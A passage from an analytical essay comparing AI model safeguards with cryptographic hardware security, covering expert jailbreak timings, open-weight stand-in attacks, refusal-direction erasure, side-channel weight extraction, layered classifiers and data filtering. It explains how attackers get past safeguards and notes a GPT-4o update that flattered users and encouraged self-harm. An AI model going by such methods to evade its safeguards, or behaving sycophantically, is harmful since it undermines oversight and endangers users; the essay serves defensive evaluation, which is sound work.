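The 10-minute and seven-hour tests both concerned biological misuse and were run on systems released six months apart. In the 10-minute test, the expert found and used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour test, on the later system, required a new jailbreak.

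The 40-fold difference therefore reflects more than the later system's better safeguards, because the expert who attacked the earlier system could use somebody else's discovery. In ENISA's terms, the earlier test was closer to exploitation and the later one to identification. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it doesn't estimate how long they would take to copy one.

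Other systems remain much weaker. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent closed systems. Attacks on open-weight models were very quick, taking about as long as attacks on the less well-defended closed models. Keeping the weights closed lets a company build stronger safeguards but doesn't provide them by itself.

Tests in 2026 concerned mainly cybersecurity:

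| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time | What helped the testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier closed system, 2024–25 | biological | 10 minutes | a publicly known weakness |
| Later closed system, 2024–25 | biological | over 7 hours | no ready-made attack |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | cyber | 6 hours | not specified |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | cyber | often within hours | inside views of the safeguards |

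The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

AISI had much better visibility in the next round, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes as grey-box access. AISI's testers could read the monitor's written reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in, whereas an ordinary attacker usually learns only that the system has blocked his request. The testers found universal jailbreaks in every round, and these appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

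OpenAI gave similar views to four private testing companies and wrote that this let them look for weak points "far more systematically" than they could through the ordinary product. This is plausible, but nobody ran the same test without the extra information. The six hours for GPT-5.5 can't serve as a comparison, because OpenAI has since strengthened the safeguards. It says those on the most capable GPT-5.6 model block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity.

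Automated search using a great deal of computing power didn't produce an attack as strong as the AISI experts' attack. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on a single high-end chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the best jailbreak let the model complete 83% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards on, this fell to 10%, and after further fixes it fell to zero. OpenAI and AISI used different tests, so their results can't be compared directly, but they suggest that the experts' skill and what they could see of the safeguards helped a lot.

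### Whether the strongest attacks used internals

The published accounts of these tests don't attribute any successful attack to the model's weights or activations. OpenAI says AISI used insights into the system's design to create attacks in the 2025 tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Those insights concern how the safeguards fit together rather than what happens inside the neural network.

Automated prompting also helps defeat safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI testers sending thousands of automatically generated prompts to an unnamed system until it gave a dangerous answer. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

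Interpretability may still have contributed indirectly. Expert testers read the research, and a paper about refusal could give them an idea for an ordinary prompt that works without access to the model's internals. But public evidence indicates that attackers can defeat strong closed systems within hours without knowledge of the models' internals, which limits how much time that knowledge could save.

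### Attacking a closed model through a stand-in

Publishing a model's weights doesn't seem to make its safeguards more fragile against attackers who only send prompts. Hong and colleagues tried the same 16 black-box attacks on six models available only through a provider's service and on the five open-weight models in the table above. The attacks produced newly harmful answers in 20.4% of cases for the service-only models and 21.2% for the open-weight models. The difference is well within the margin of error, which runs from 1.3 points lower for the open-weight models to 2.8 points higher.

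The similar rates hide large differences between the groups:

| | Models reached through a provider | Models run from their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers with no attack | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Newly harmful answers after an attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Harmful answers that the attack made harmless | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Harmful answers after an attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

The third row is surprising because attacks are meant to make models less safe. Many attacks disguise a request, and the smaller open-weight models sometimes couldn't understand the result. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55% of the plain requests but only 25% of the disguised ones. A more capable model with the same refusal training might have understood the disguised requests and answered more of them.

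Hong and colleagues warn that the groups' models differ in size, safety training and how providers serve them, as well as in access. Access doesn't cleanly separate the groups, because the first includes DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public. The models also vary far more within each group than between groups. The attacks produced newly harmful answers in 4.7% of cases for GPT-5.2 and in 36.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

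Above all, the attackers used no knowledge of model internals against either group, so the comparison can't measure how much that knowledge helps. It matters for closed systems mainly if an attacker can study an open-weight model and use what he learns against a closed one. The open-weight model then serves as a stand-in, like a sibling device in ENISA's method or the practice card in a template attack.

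Hong and colleagues list stand-ins as an established way to reduce the number of queries an attacker sends to the real target. This could help against a company that bans suspicious accounts, since the attacker can fail as often as he likes on his own computer. But their survey doesn't measure how often an attack developed on a stand-in works on the target.

Even a low success rate could be useful to an attacker. If each attack that works on the stand-in has an independent 5% chance of working on the target, an attacker with 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one works. Attacks based on the same explanation would probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the real chance would be lower.

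The general idea may transfer between models, but the details may not. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction controlling refusal in all 13 models they studied, but they had to find it separately in each. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. An attacker who knows that a closed model probably has such a direction still doesn't know where it is, and couldn't erase it through a chat window even if they did.

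The stand-in model may also be a poor guide to the target. *Breaking Bad* found large differences between models from different developers, and between sizes within the same family. An open-weight model on the attacker's own computer also lacks the separate classifiers and account checks that surround a closed one, so he can't use it to practise against them.

### How to measure the saving properly

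A fair test would compare equally skilled attackers on the same target, with the same definition of success, and give the interpretability finding to only some of them. Access needs to vary separately, which makes four groups. The times in this example are invented:

| Average time to a working attack | Without the finding | With the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| Prompts and weights | 1 hour | 30 minutes |

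In this case, having the weights, without the finding, saves an attacker seven hours. The finding saves attackers without the weights two hours, a quarter of their time, and saves attackers with the weights half an hour, which is half of theirs. Anyone who reports a single figure for the value of interpretability would have to say which attackers it applies to.

The attackers who have the weights should be allowed to retrain the model, since real attackers could. A test that limited them to writing prompts would overstate how much the finding helps, because it would rule out retraining, which takes little effort. The attackers' final model would also have to remain good at the harmful task.

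An attack's reported success rate can depend more on how success is defined than on the attack itself. Hong and colleagues used a language model to judge whether answers were harmful. It marked 83–94% of a set of answers as harmful when shown the attacker's rewritten prompt, but only 3–18% of the same answers when shown the original request. For this reason, the 80–95% and 91% success rates reported for interpretability-based attacks can't be compared with each other or with the survey's figures. AISI's criterion is stricter because it also includes the accuracy of the answers.

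An experiment that compares attackers with and without an interpretability finding must also give both groups the same tools. One attack in the survey uses a second language model to rewrite requests, and changing only that model raised the attack's success rate against the same target from 27% to 61%. If the group with the finding also had a better rewriting model, a researcher could easily attribute that model's effect to interpretability.

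Skill is harder to control because an attacker who has beaten a system once will be faster the second time, so the same person can't test it both with and without the finding. Assigning each attacker to one condition at random solves this if there are enough attackers, but experts are scarce and their times probably vary widely. Some may not succeed before the test ends. Leaving them out would make the safeguards look weaker than they are, so the researchers would have to count them as taking at least the full time allowed.

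Most experts already know the 2024 result on refusal, so nobody can recruit a comparable group that hasn't heard of it. The test would work better with a finding that the developer hasn't yet published. Half the attackers would receive the finding. Afterwards, a separate group could receive a successful attacker's instructions, to measure how long it takes to repeat the attack.

Companies already have most of what they need to test whether inside knowledge of safeguards helps people defeat them faster. All four private companies that tested GPT-5.6 received the same inside view of its safeguards. With more testers, OpenAI could have given half of them only the ordinary product and compared how long each group took to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which could at least give such tests a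 shared definition of success.

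## Do masking, noise and redundancy have counterparts in neural networks?

Masking keeps protecting a chip after its design becomes public, because the attacker still doesn't know the random numbers used in the current run. Engineers have built neural-network chips that use this kind of masking. It protects the weights from someone who measures the chip, but it doesn't prevent jailbreaks. Developers defend against jailbreaks and retraining with other methods, some of which resemble hardware countermeasures only loosely.

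### What measurements recover from neural-network chips

Many companies put trained models in cameras, drones and cars, where a buyer can open the case and attach a probe. The weights are then the secret, like the key in a bank card. Someone who extracts them gains white-box access to a model that its owner meant to keep closed. The basic method resembles differential power analysis. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts the chip's signal for known inputs, and keeps the guess whose predictions best fit the measured traces.

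In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used an electromagnetic probe to recover neural network weights from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. The attack assumes physical access, an identical device to practise on, and knowledge of the network's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers). Recording took ten days on the Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, and aligning the recordings took another day or two. Recovering each weight then took five or six minutes of computing.

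At five minutes per weight, a network with a million weights would take one computer nine and a half years. The work divides easily, so 1,000 computers would finish in three and a half days. A language model with a billion weights would take the same 1,000 computers nine and a half years.

Small errors in the recovered weights make later layers harder to attack. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) surveyed these attacks in *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* and found that most had recovered only a handful of weights, often nine, from a network's first layer. To attack the second layer, the attacker has to calculate its inputs from the weights already recovered. In MobileNet, a common image network, each of those inputs depends on 27 first-layer weights. If the errors in those weights are independent, their combined variance is 27 times that of a single error. In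 a simulation, the recovered weights needed a correlation above 0.9994 with the true ones for the copy to classify about 78% of images correctly. The best attacks at the time reached 0.9975.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, asked how hard full recovery would be under ideal conditions. They simulated an attacker who sees the leaked signal with no noise at all, and counted the traces he needs for a copy as accurate as the original:

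| Target | Layers | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | counted as 1 | fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | more than 200,000 |

Recovering the exact weights was harder still and could take more than 150,000 traces even for simple networks. With a realistic amount of noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million.

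One reason is rounding. Neural networks often store numbers in a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 1/128, about 0.0078, between 8 and 16. If a running total is 8, adding either 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so an attacker who observes the total can't tell which the chip added. The other reason is that an image network discards information. Very different photographs of cats end up as similar numbers in the later layers, so the signal varies less and gives the attacker less to compare. A cipher does the opposite, because its designers want every small change in the input to scramble everything that follows.

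Nobody designed this resistance, and it may shrink as attacks improve. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer network running on Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that large models rely on. In an exploratory study of language models running on a desktop graphics card, they also picked up the card's signals from a metre away through glass. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) says this kind of research has still largely not explored the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

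Users' data can leak too. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, used voltage fluctuations inside the chip to reconstruct images and sound recordings that people had fed to a network. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of recovery to the prompts and answers of language models that run on local devices.

### Masked networks

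A masked network splits its numbers into random shares, as a masked cipher does. For most of the arithmetic, combining the shares by addition is more convenient than combining them by XOR. Suppose the chip works modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and has to multiply a weight of 7 by an input of 3. It draws one share at random, 62, and sets the other to 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which leaves 7. It multiplies each share by 3 to get 86 and 35. These add up to 121, which leaves 21, the product of 7 and 3. Neither share on its own reveals anything about the weight.

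Other steps are harder. Many networks replace every negative number with zero, but neither 86 nor 35 alone is enough to determine whether the number they represent is negative. The chip has to work this out from both shares without combining them, which takes a good deal of extra circuitry.

Two early designs show how much masking can add to running time and chip area. *MaskedNet* (2019) processes its two shares one after the other, so a run takes 7,248 clock cycles instead of 3,192. *BoMaNet* (2020), the first design to mask every operation in a network, adds only 3.5% to the running time but takes up 5.9 times the area on the chip. Both networks are small, and a company that needed six times as much silicon for a large language model would probably look for another solution.

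*MaskedNet* also combines protections of different quality. Its designers left one bit of each share unmasked and tried to hide it by balancing the circuit, but it became visible after about 40,000 traces. An attack that combined the readings of two masked shares needed significantly fewer traces, so the unmasked bit wasn't the weakest point.

Software can do something similar with separate computers. In *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a user splits a confidential prompt into random shares and sends one to each of two servers. The servers run a language model together, and neither learns the prompt as long as they don't pool their shares. During the calculation they publish some values with a random mask added, and they must use a new mask for every value. If they used the mask 57 for two secret values, 12 and 30, they would publish 69 and 87, and anybody could subtract one from the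 other and learn that the secrets differ by 18.

*FuseFSS* runs 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best earlier system of its kind, but calculating on shares is still slow. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that going from two parties to five raises the time to run a small neural network from under a second to several seconds, not counting network communication.

Masked neural networks, like masked ciphers, can stay secure when everyone knows the method. But a masked network computes the same function as an unmasked one, so it responds to a jailbreak the same way. Masking can help a company keep a closed model's weights secret, and so keep attackers from retraining it, but it doesn't help with an open-weight model, whose weights are already public.

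Owners of ordinary commercial chips can't add masking circuits to them. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) found a substitute for these circuits that works on the Edge TPU, a small Google chip for running neural networks. They train several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights, and the chip randomly picks one version of each layer for every run. Ten layers with three versions each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions, and accuracy changed by less than 1%.

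Switching versions is closer to fresh randomness than anything else on an unmodified chip, but it works like noise. In masking, a random share can take any value, while a layer here has only three sets of weights, which never change. An attacker who studies only the first layer faces three possibilities, not 59,049. Kurian and colleagues show that switching versions leaves the average signal unchanged and increases the scatter around it. They judged most of a network protected because a standard leakage score stayed below 4.5. That score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so four times as many traces would raise a score of 3 to 6, which is above the threshold.

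### Spreading refusal through the network

If one direction in a model's activations controls refusal, an obvious defense is to make refusal depend on more than that direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried this in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025). They trained three small open models to explain at length why a request is harmful before declining it, so that refusal no longer depended on the first few words of the reply. When they erased the refusal direction, these models' refusal rates fell by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for ordinary models.

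This looks like masking, since both methods take something that sat in one place and divide it into parts. The parts behave very differently, though. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse a certain request has a strength of 12. The table compares a network that spreads it over fixed weights with one that splits it into random shares modulo 100:

| | Fixed parts | Random shares |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 5 + 4 + 3 | 87 + 25 |
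| Second run | 5 + 4 + 3 | 41 + 71 |
| What one part reveals | some of the refusal | nothing |
| Effect of studying many runs | a clearer picture of every part | none, if only one share leaks |

Spreading refusal over three fixed parts of a network may triple an attacker's work, because each part's piece of the refusal is the same every time. In a noisy masked chip, by contrast, each added share multiplies the work.

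Developers can't easily fix this by making the parts random. Someone who runs a downloaded model also runs its random number generator and can replace it with one that always returns zero. Masking relies on the device running its program unaltered while the attacker only watches.

The test results still show that refusal needn't depend on a single direction, and that a modest change in training can defeat a known attack. But they don't establish how well the models would resist an attacker who set out to defeat the new training, or one who retrained the model.

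### Smoothing with random noise

In hardware, noise hides the signal that an attacker is trying to measure. Machine-learning researchers instead use noise to make a network's decisions less sensitive to small changes in its input. An image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a cat may label it a toaster after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out how far noise can protect against this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, classifies the copies, and takes the most common answer. If *p*A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer and *p*B is the probability of the runner-up, the answer can't change as long as the input moves by less than

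*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of the curve lies below that point, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. For σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, the result is

*R* = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

To see where this comes from, suppose a straight boundary separates cats from toasters, and 99% of the noisy copies land on the cat side. The original must then lie 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that is a distance of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that a straight boundary is the worst case, so a curved boundary can't come any closer without changing the 99% figure.

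The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which usually run from 0 to 1. With a radius of 1.16, an attacker could change every number by 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness that a screen can show, or change only one number from 0 to 1.

The guarantee also takes computation, because the defender has to estimate *p*A by sampling. To be 99.9% sure that *p*A is at least 0.99 for a single decision, he has to run the classifier on 688 noisy copies and get the same answer every time.

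Smoothing satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle within its radius, because the proof holds even if the attacker knows the weights, the value of σ and the whole procedure. In this respect it is better than noise in a chip, which an attacker can average away. But it covers only small numerical changes.

Text doesn't change by small amounts, since no word is 0.003 away from "window". A defender can instead add noise to the numbers that represent each word, but replacing one word can change thousands of them at once. If 4,000 numbers each shift by 0.05, the Euclidean distance is about 3.2, well outside the radius. Other versions of smoothing delete or replace words at random and guarantee the answer against a limited number of edits. However, a person who rewrites a harmful request has no reason to stay within that limit. "Please close the window" and "It's getting chilly in here" can be the same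 request, even though they have no words in common.

Randomness can even help an attacker who is able to try repeatedly. Suppose a partly random safeguard blocks a certain harmful request 99% of the time. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and after 500 attempts the chance is over 99%. Language models have this problem by default, because they generate text by random sampling. A developer can reduce it by storing and reusing earlier decisions, or by banning accounts that keep trying, just as a chip can limit how often it uses a key.

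The natural noise in AI chips cannot replace a designed defence. Some new chips calculate with analog memory cells, which vary from one to the next and fluctuate at random. Sapui (2026), in *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, found in simulations that these imperfections depend on the data in the cells, so they helped reveal the weights instead of hiding them.

### Layers of classifiers and monitors

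Redundancy protects a chip by checking its computations, and AI companies use it by layering safeguards. One classifier screens the request, the model itself may refuse, and a second classifier screens the answer. If each of the three layers misses 10% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because developers often train the layers on similar examples. Suppose that 5% of harmful requests use an unusual disguise that no layer recognises. Each layer also misses about 5.3% of the other requests, which brings its total to the same 10%. The combined result is much worse:

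| Layers | Missed if failures are independent | Missed with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The third layer appears to give a tenfold improvement in the middle column but makes little difference in the last. Testing each layer separately gives 10% in both cases, so a developer can learn which column applies only by testing the layers together.

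Both columns also assume that harmful requests arrive at random. An attacker looks for the blind spot, and once he finds it, everything he sends can pass through. The miss rate is then a poor measure of the system's safety, and the time it takes to find the blind spot is more useful.

In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues tested a layered system with classifiers that screened both inputs and outputs. The classifiers stopped every request in a set of clearly harmful ones under existing attacks, but an attack adapted to the layers succeeded 71% of the time. The pattern was similar for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's figures show automated attacks falling to zero after fixes, but AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks. Layers clearly stop many attacks, but tests using attacks that ignore the layers don't reliably predict how well the system will resist attacks that account for them.

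What a system tells the user matters for the same reason. Layered safeguards multiply an attacker's work only if the attacker can't test each layer separately, so a system that reveals which layer blocked a request gives away more than one that just declines.

The RSA signature check described earlier avoids most of these problems because only the correct signature passes it. No equation defines a harmless answer, so an output classifier learns its standard from examples, like the model it checks, and may have learned some of the same mistakes.

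Designers can still make the layers differ, as they do when one circuit encrypts and another decrypts. A classifier that sees only the answer isn't affected by a disguise that exists only in the request. Account-level measures rely on a customer's history, which has little to do with the wording of a single prompt. These differences should reduce the overlap between the layers' failures, but measuring the reduction requires testing the layers together.

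Every layer also blocks some honest users. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary requests, and they rarely block the same ones, together they block nearly 3%. Hardware designers don't face quite this trade-off, because masking slows a chip down but never makes its output wrong.

Redundancy inside a neural network helps it tolerate random errors quite well, since each output depends on many numbers, but it offers less protection against deliberate faults. Sapui studied an extreme case, hyperdimensional computing, which represents each item by a list of thousands of numbers so that a few wrong ones hardly matter. Well-aimed voltage faults still caused precise misclassifications. Meyers took a more promising approach, using voltage sensors on the chip to detect faults while the network ran, with very little extra hardware. Because these sensors measure voltage rather than the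 network's output, they are less likely to fail when the network does.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some smart cards detect tampering and disable themselves. Developers of open-weight models have tried to get a similar effect through training. They simulate an attack that retrains the model on harmful material, then adjust the weights so that such retraining works more slowly. They repeat these two steps many times while also training the model to stay useful.

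*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of training data, reports that methods for making models resist tampering have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of adversarial retraining. A step is one round of adjusting the weights, and ordinary training runs take many thousands of steps.

A tamper-resistant card has a sensor that may destroy its key during an attack, and the attacker has a limited number of cards. A file of weights has no equivalent defense, because the attacker keeps a clean copy and can start again from it if an attempt ruins the model. He can also change his training method, while the developer had to guess in advance which methods to imitate. This kind of resistance makes each attempt take more work, but it doesn't limit the number of attempts or depend on anything the attacker lacks.

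### Leaving dangerous material out

A card can't leak a key it doesn't contain. Similarly, removing dangerous material from a model's training data should leave less for a jailbreak or retraining to reveal.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues tried this at Anthropic with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They used a classifier to find the harmful documents and trained new models without them. On a test of harmful knowledge, the models' lead over random guessing shrank by 33%, while their useful abilities survived. If guessing scores 25% and an unfiltered model 34%, a reduction of that size would lower the score by only three percentage points, to 31%.

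*Deep Ignorance* tested whether such ignorance lasts. The researchers used a keyword list and a classifier to filter out text related to biological threats, which removed 8–9% of the data (University of Oxford, 2025). The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, using about 300 million tokens, compared with a few dozen steps for the earlier methods. It makes sense that filtering would last longer, because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights and an attacker only has to get the model to use it, whereas after filtering the attacker has to teach the model the subject.

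He can also give the model the missing information. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous material when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. The researchers therefore recommend filtering as one of several layers of defense.

Results for biological models, which learn from protein or gene sequences instead of ordinary text, are less encouraging. In October 2026, AISI published a study of filtering in open-weight protein models. It found that filtering weakened the dangerous abilities and largely spared the others, but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes attempts to recover the removed knowledge by retraining the models and by examining their internals, and concludes that filtering alone isn't enough.

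Part of the difference is that a card's key is a random number that exists in one or two places, so an attacker who doesn't find it on the card can't look it up elsewhere. Dangerous knowledge often exists outside the model, so the protection filtering gives depends on how hard the missing material is to find and how much of it a model needs to match an unfiltered one.

Explaining how filtering works gives an attacker little help, which is also true of the best hardware defences. An attacker who knows exactly which documents the developer removed still has to obtain them and train the model on them. Interpretability can't reveal knowledge that a model never learned, although it may show that the filter missed more than the developer thought.

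### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Kocher wanted evaluators of chips to have the full design, because many protections work only against testers who don't understand them. Defences for neural networks also need to be tested by people who know how they work. In an adaptive evaluation, testers use that knowledge to design attacks against the defence. A static evaluation reruns a fixed list of attacks published before the defence existed.

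In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Running more of the same attacks doesn't solve the problem. If 300 attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. But that estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the defence, because they will make attempts of a different kind. A more informative report would state what the testers knew, what access they had, how long they worked, and whether they were still making progress when they stopped.

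Unlike tests, proofs cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Proofs show that smoothing protects against small numerical changes and that masking protects chips whose leaks are independent and noisy enough. Nobody has proved anything comparable for trained refusal, layered classifiers or data filtering, so the evidence for them depends on the skill of the people who tried to defeat them.

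## Where does the comparison with cryptographic hardware fail?

### The missing key

The long-term secret key in a bank card that uses AES can be as short as 16 bytes, and if someone learns it, the bank issues a new, unrelated key. An open-weight model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 gigabytes, and none of those weights are secret. The model's refusals come from the same weights as its abilities, so anyone who downloads the model already has every weight the safeguard depends on.

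The hardest part of most attacks on a chip is getting information out of it. An attacker with an open-weight model can skip that step and only has to change the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) says that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful retraining "sufficiently onerous". People have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

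A closed model's weights are secret, but they make a poor cryptographic key. If they leak, the company can't replace them with new ones picked at random, as it could a key. It has to train another model at great expense, and if it uses similar data and methods, the new model may well refuse in a similar way. Attackers also don't need the weights to jailbreak a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that they may be able to find its weaknesses by studying a similar open model.

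The comparison holds up better as advice to evaluators. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, applies Kerckhoffs's principle to neural networks. It recommends that evaluators assume as little secrecy as possible and treat the type of defence as known to the attacker. Evaluators can follow this advice even if the system has no key.

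### Reading a secret and changing behaviour

Power analysis extracts the key from a smart card that is working exactly as its maker intended. A jailbreak makes a model do something its developer trained it not to do, and the attacker usually learns no secret about the model.

Fault attacks are a closer relative because they also make a device misbehave. In the RSA attack the misbehaviour is only a means of finding the key, but a voltage glitch that gets past an access check is very similar to a jailbreak. The chip does something it should have refused to do, and the attacker may never learn the password. What he needs for the next use differs from attack to attack:

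| Attack | What the attacker gets | What he needs next time |
|---|---|---|
| Power analysis of a card | the key | only the key |
| Glitch past an access check | whatever the check protected | the device and another glitch |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | a forbidden answer | the service, an account and a prompt that still works |
| Retraining of an open-weight model | a model that no longer refuses | his own copy |

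Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model has to use the company's service for every answer, which gives the company repeated chances to detect them. A retrained open-weight model is more like a stolen key, because one person can retrain it and share the file with others.

An attacker also learns less from failed attempts against a model than against cryptographic hardware. He can recover a key from hardware by averaging a thousand power traces, even if each trace is almost useless by itself. He may learn something from a thousand refused prompts, but he has no formula for estimating how close he is to succeeding. The calculations that relate noise to the number of traces needed therefore have no counterpart for jailbreaks.

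Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change within machine learning in *Position*. In earlier research on image classifiers, the strongest attackers could read the weights but not alter them. Letting them retrain the classifier would have made the problem trivial, since they could train it to be inaccurate. Researchers who study language models now have to consider attackers who can both read and alter the weights.

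ENISA's points method works quite well for both extracting a key and bypassing a check, because its evaluators score the two kinds of attack in the same way.

### How an attacker knows that he has succeeded

An attacker can check a possible AES key by encrypting a message whose encrypted form he already knows. A wrong 128-bit key has about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of producing the right result. The check is quick enough that he can use it to finish an incomplete attack. If his power traces reveal all but 40 bits of the key, about 1.1 trillion possible keys remain, and a computer that tests a billion per second can try them all in about 18 minutes.

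Harmful answers don't come with such a check. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. If an answer describes a ten-step procedure and each step has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole procedure has only a 35% chance of being right. An expert might notice a bad step, but experts need the least help. A novice may have to try the procedure to find out whether it works, and a failed attempt may not reveal which step was wrong.

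Once the model stops refusing, the attacker still has to find out whether its answers are any good, which adds to his work, especially if he has little skill. An estimate that counts only the hours until the model stops refusing leaves out this time.

Researchers have trouble judging answers too. Rando and colleagues note that many automated judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A judge can also make a defence look stronger than it is. If a developer's output filter works much like the judge, it blocks the answers the judge would have marked as harmful, and the defence gets a nearly perfect score. The results don't show the answers that both misjudge.

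Still, researchers can measure success that comes in degrees. AISI scored laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, where anything below 5 lacked an essential part, and tested some in a laboratory. It found that non-experts who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol as a group that had only the internet. Such a study takes far more work than comparing two numbers, but it comes closer to measuring the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent.

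The difference is also smaller in cybersecurity, where an attacker can often run a program and see whether it works. An estimate of the effort needed to jailbreak a model may therefore be a better guide to the total effort needed for cyber misuse than for biological misuse.

### Nothing to write a proof against

A proof about masking first defines what the attacker can measure, how noisy the measurements are and what counts as success. It then derives the minimum number of traces the attacker needs.

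Attacks on refusal have no agreed definition of success. Suppose a developer wants a model never to help with picking locks illegally. A burglar, an apprentice locksmith and a novelist could all send the same question and receive the same answer, so whether the answer is harmful depends on facts that aren't in the text. Banning particular text doesn't solve the problem. As Rando and colleagues point out, a user could paste in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it. The model would then output harmful text without giving the user anything new.

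It is equally hard to define what the attacker may do. Researchers who study image models often let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. That problem is precisely defined but still largely unsolved. Prompts have no comparable limit, since any text could in principle produce a harmful answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites researcher Nicholas Carlini's remark that it is unclear how anyone would even check whether a model is robust to text jailbreaks.

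Without a proof, AI developers can't guarantee that an attack will take some minimum amount of effort. AISI's test shows that one expert could break a system in about seven hours, but it doesn't rule out that someone else could do it in ten minutes. If the assumptions of the proof hold, a chip designer can calculate how many shares to add to make an attack take a hundred times as long, whereas no AI developer can calculate how much more refusal training would have the same effect.

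The best reason to keep making the comparison is that the assumptions behind hardware protections often don't hold in practice. Bronchain and Standaert needed fewer than 2,000 measurements to recover the full key from ANSSI's protected AES program, which had passed its preliminary test. Chip makers, like AI developers, have to rely on testing by skilled attackers.

A security proof is useful even when a chip fails, because evaluators can find out which assumption was wrong. Bronchain and Standaert attributed their result to the limited noise in ordinary commercial chips, not to a flaw in the program's design, and expected high security to require many more shares. A developer who sees a successful jailbreak knows that one prompt works, but often doesn't know what to change to stop the next one.

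Berghoff and colleagues doubted whether anyone would ever be able to formally certify an arbitrary AI system. They suggested something like a driving test, which enforces a certain standard but doesn't guarantee that a person will drive safely.

### Repairing a service, a card and a download

A company that hosts a model can change it for everyone at once, whereas a card's hardware protections stay the same until the card expires. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI can stop distributing it but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

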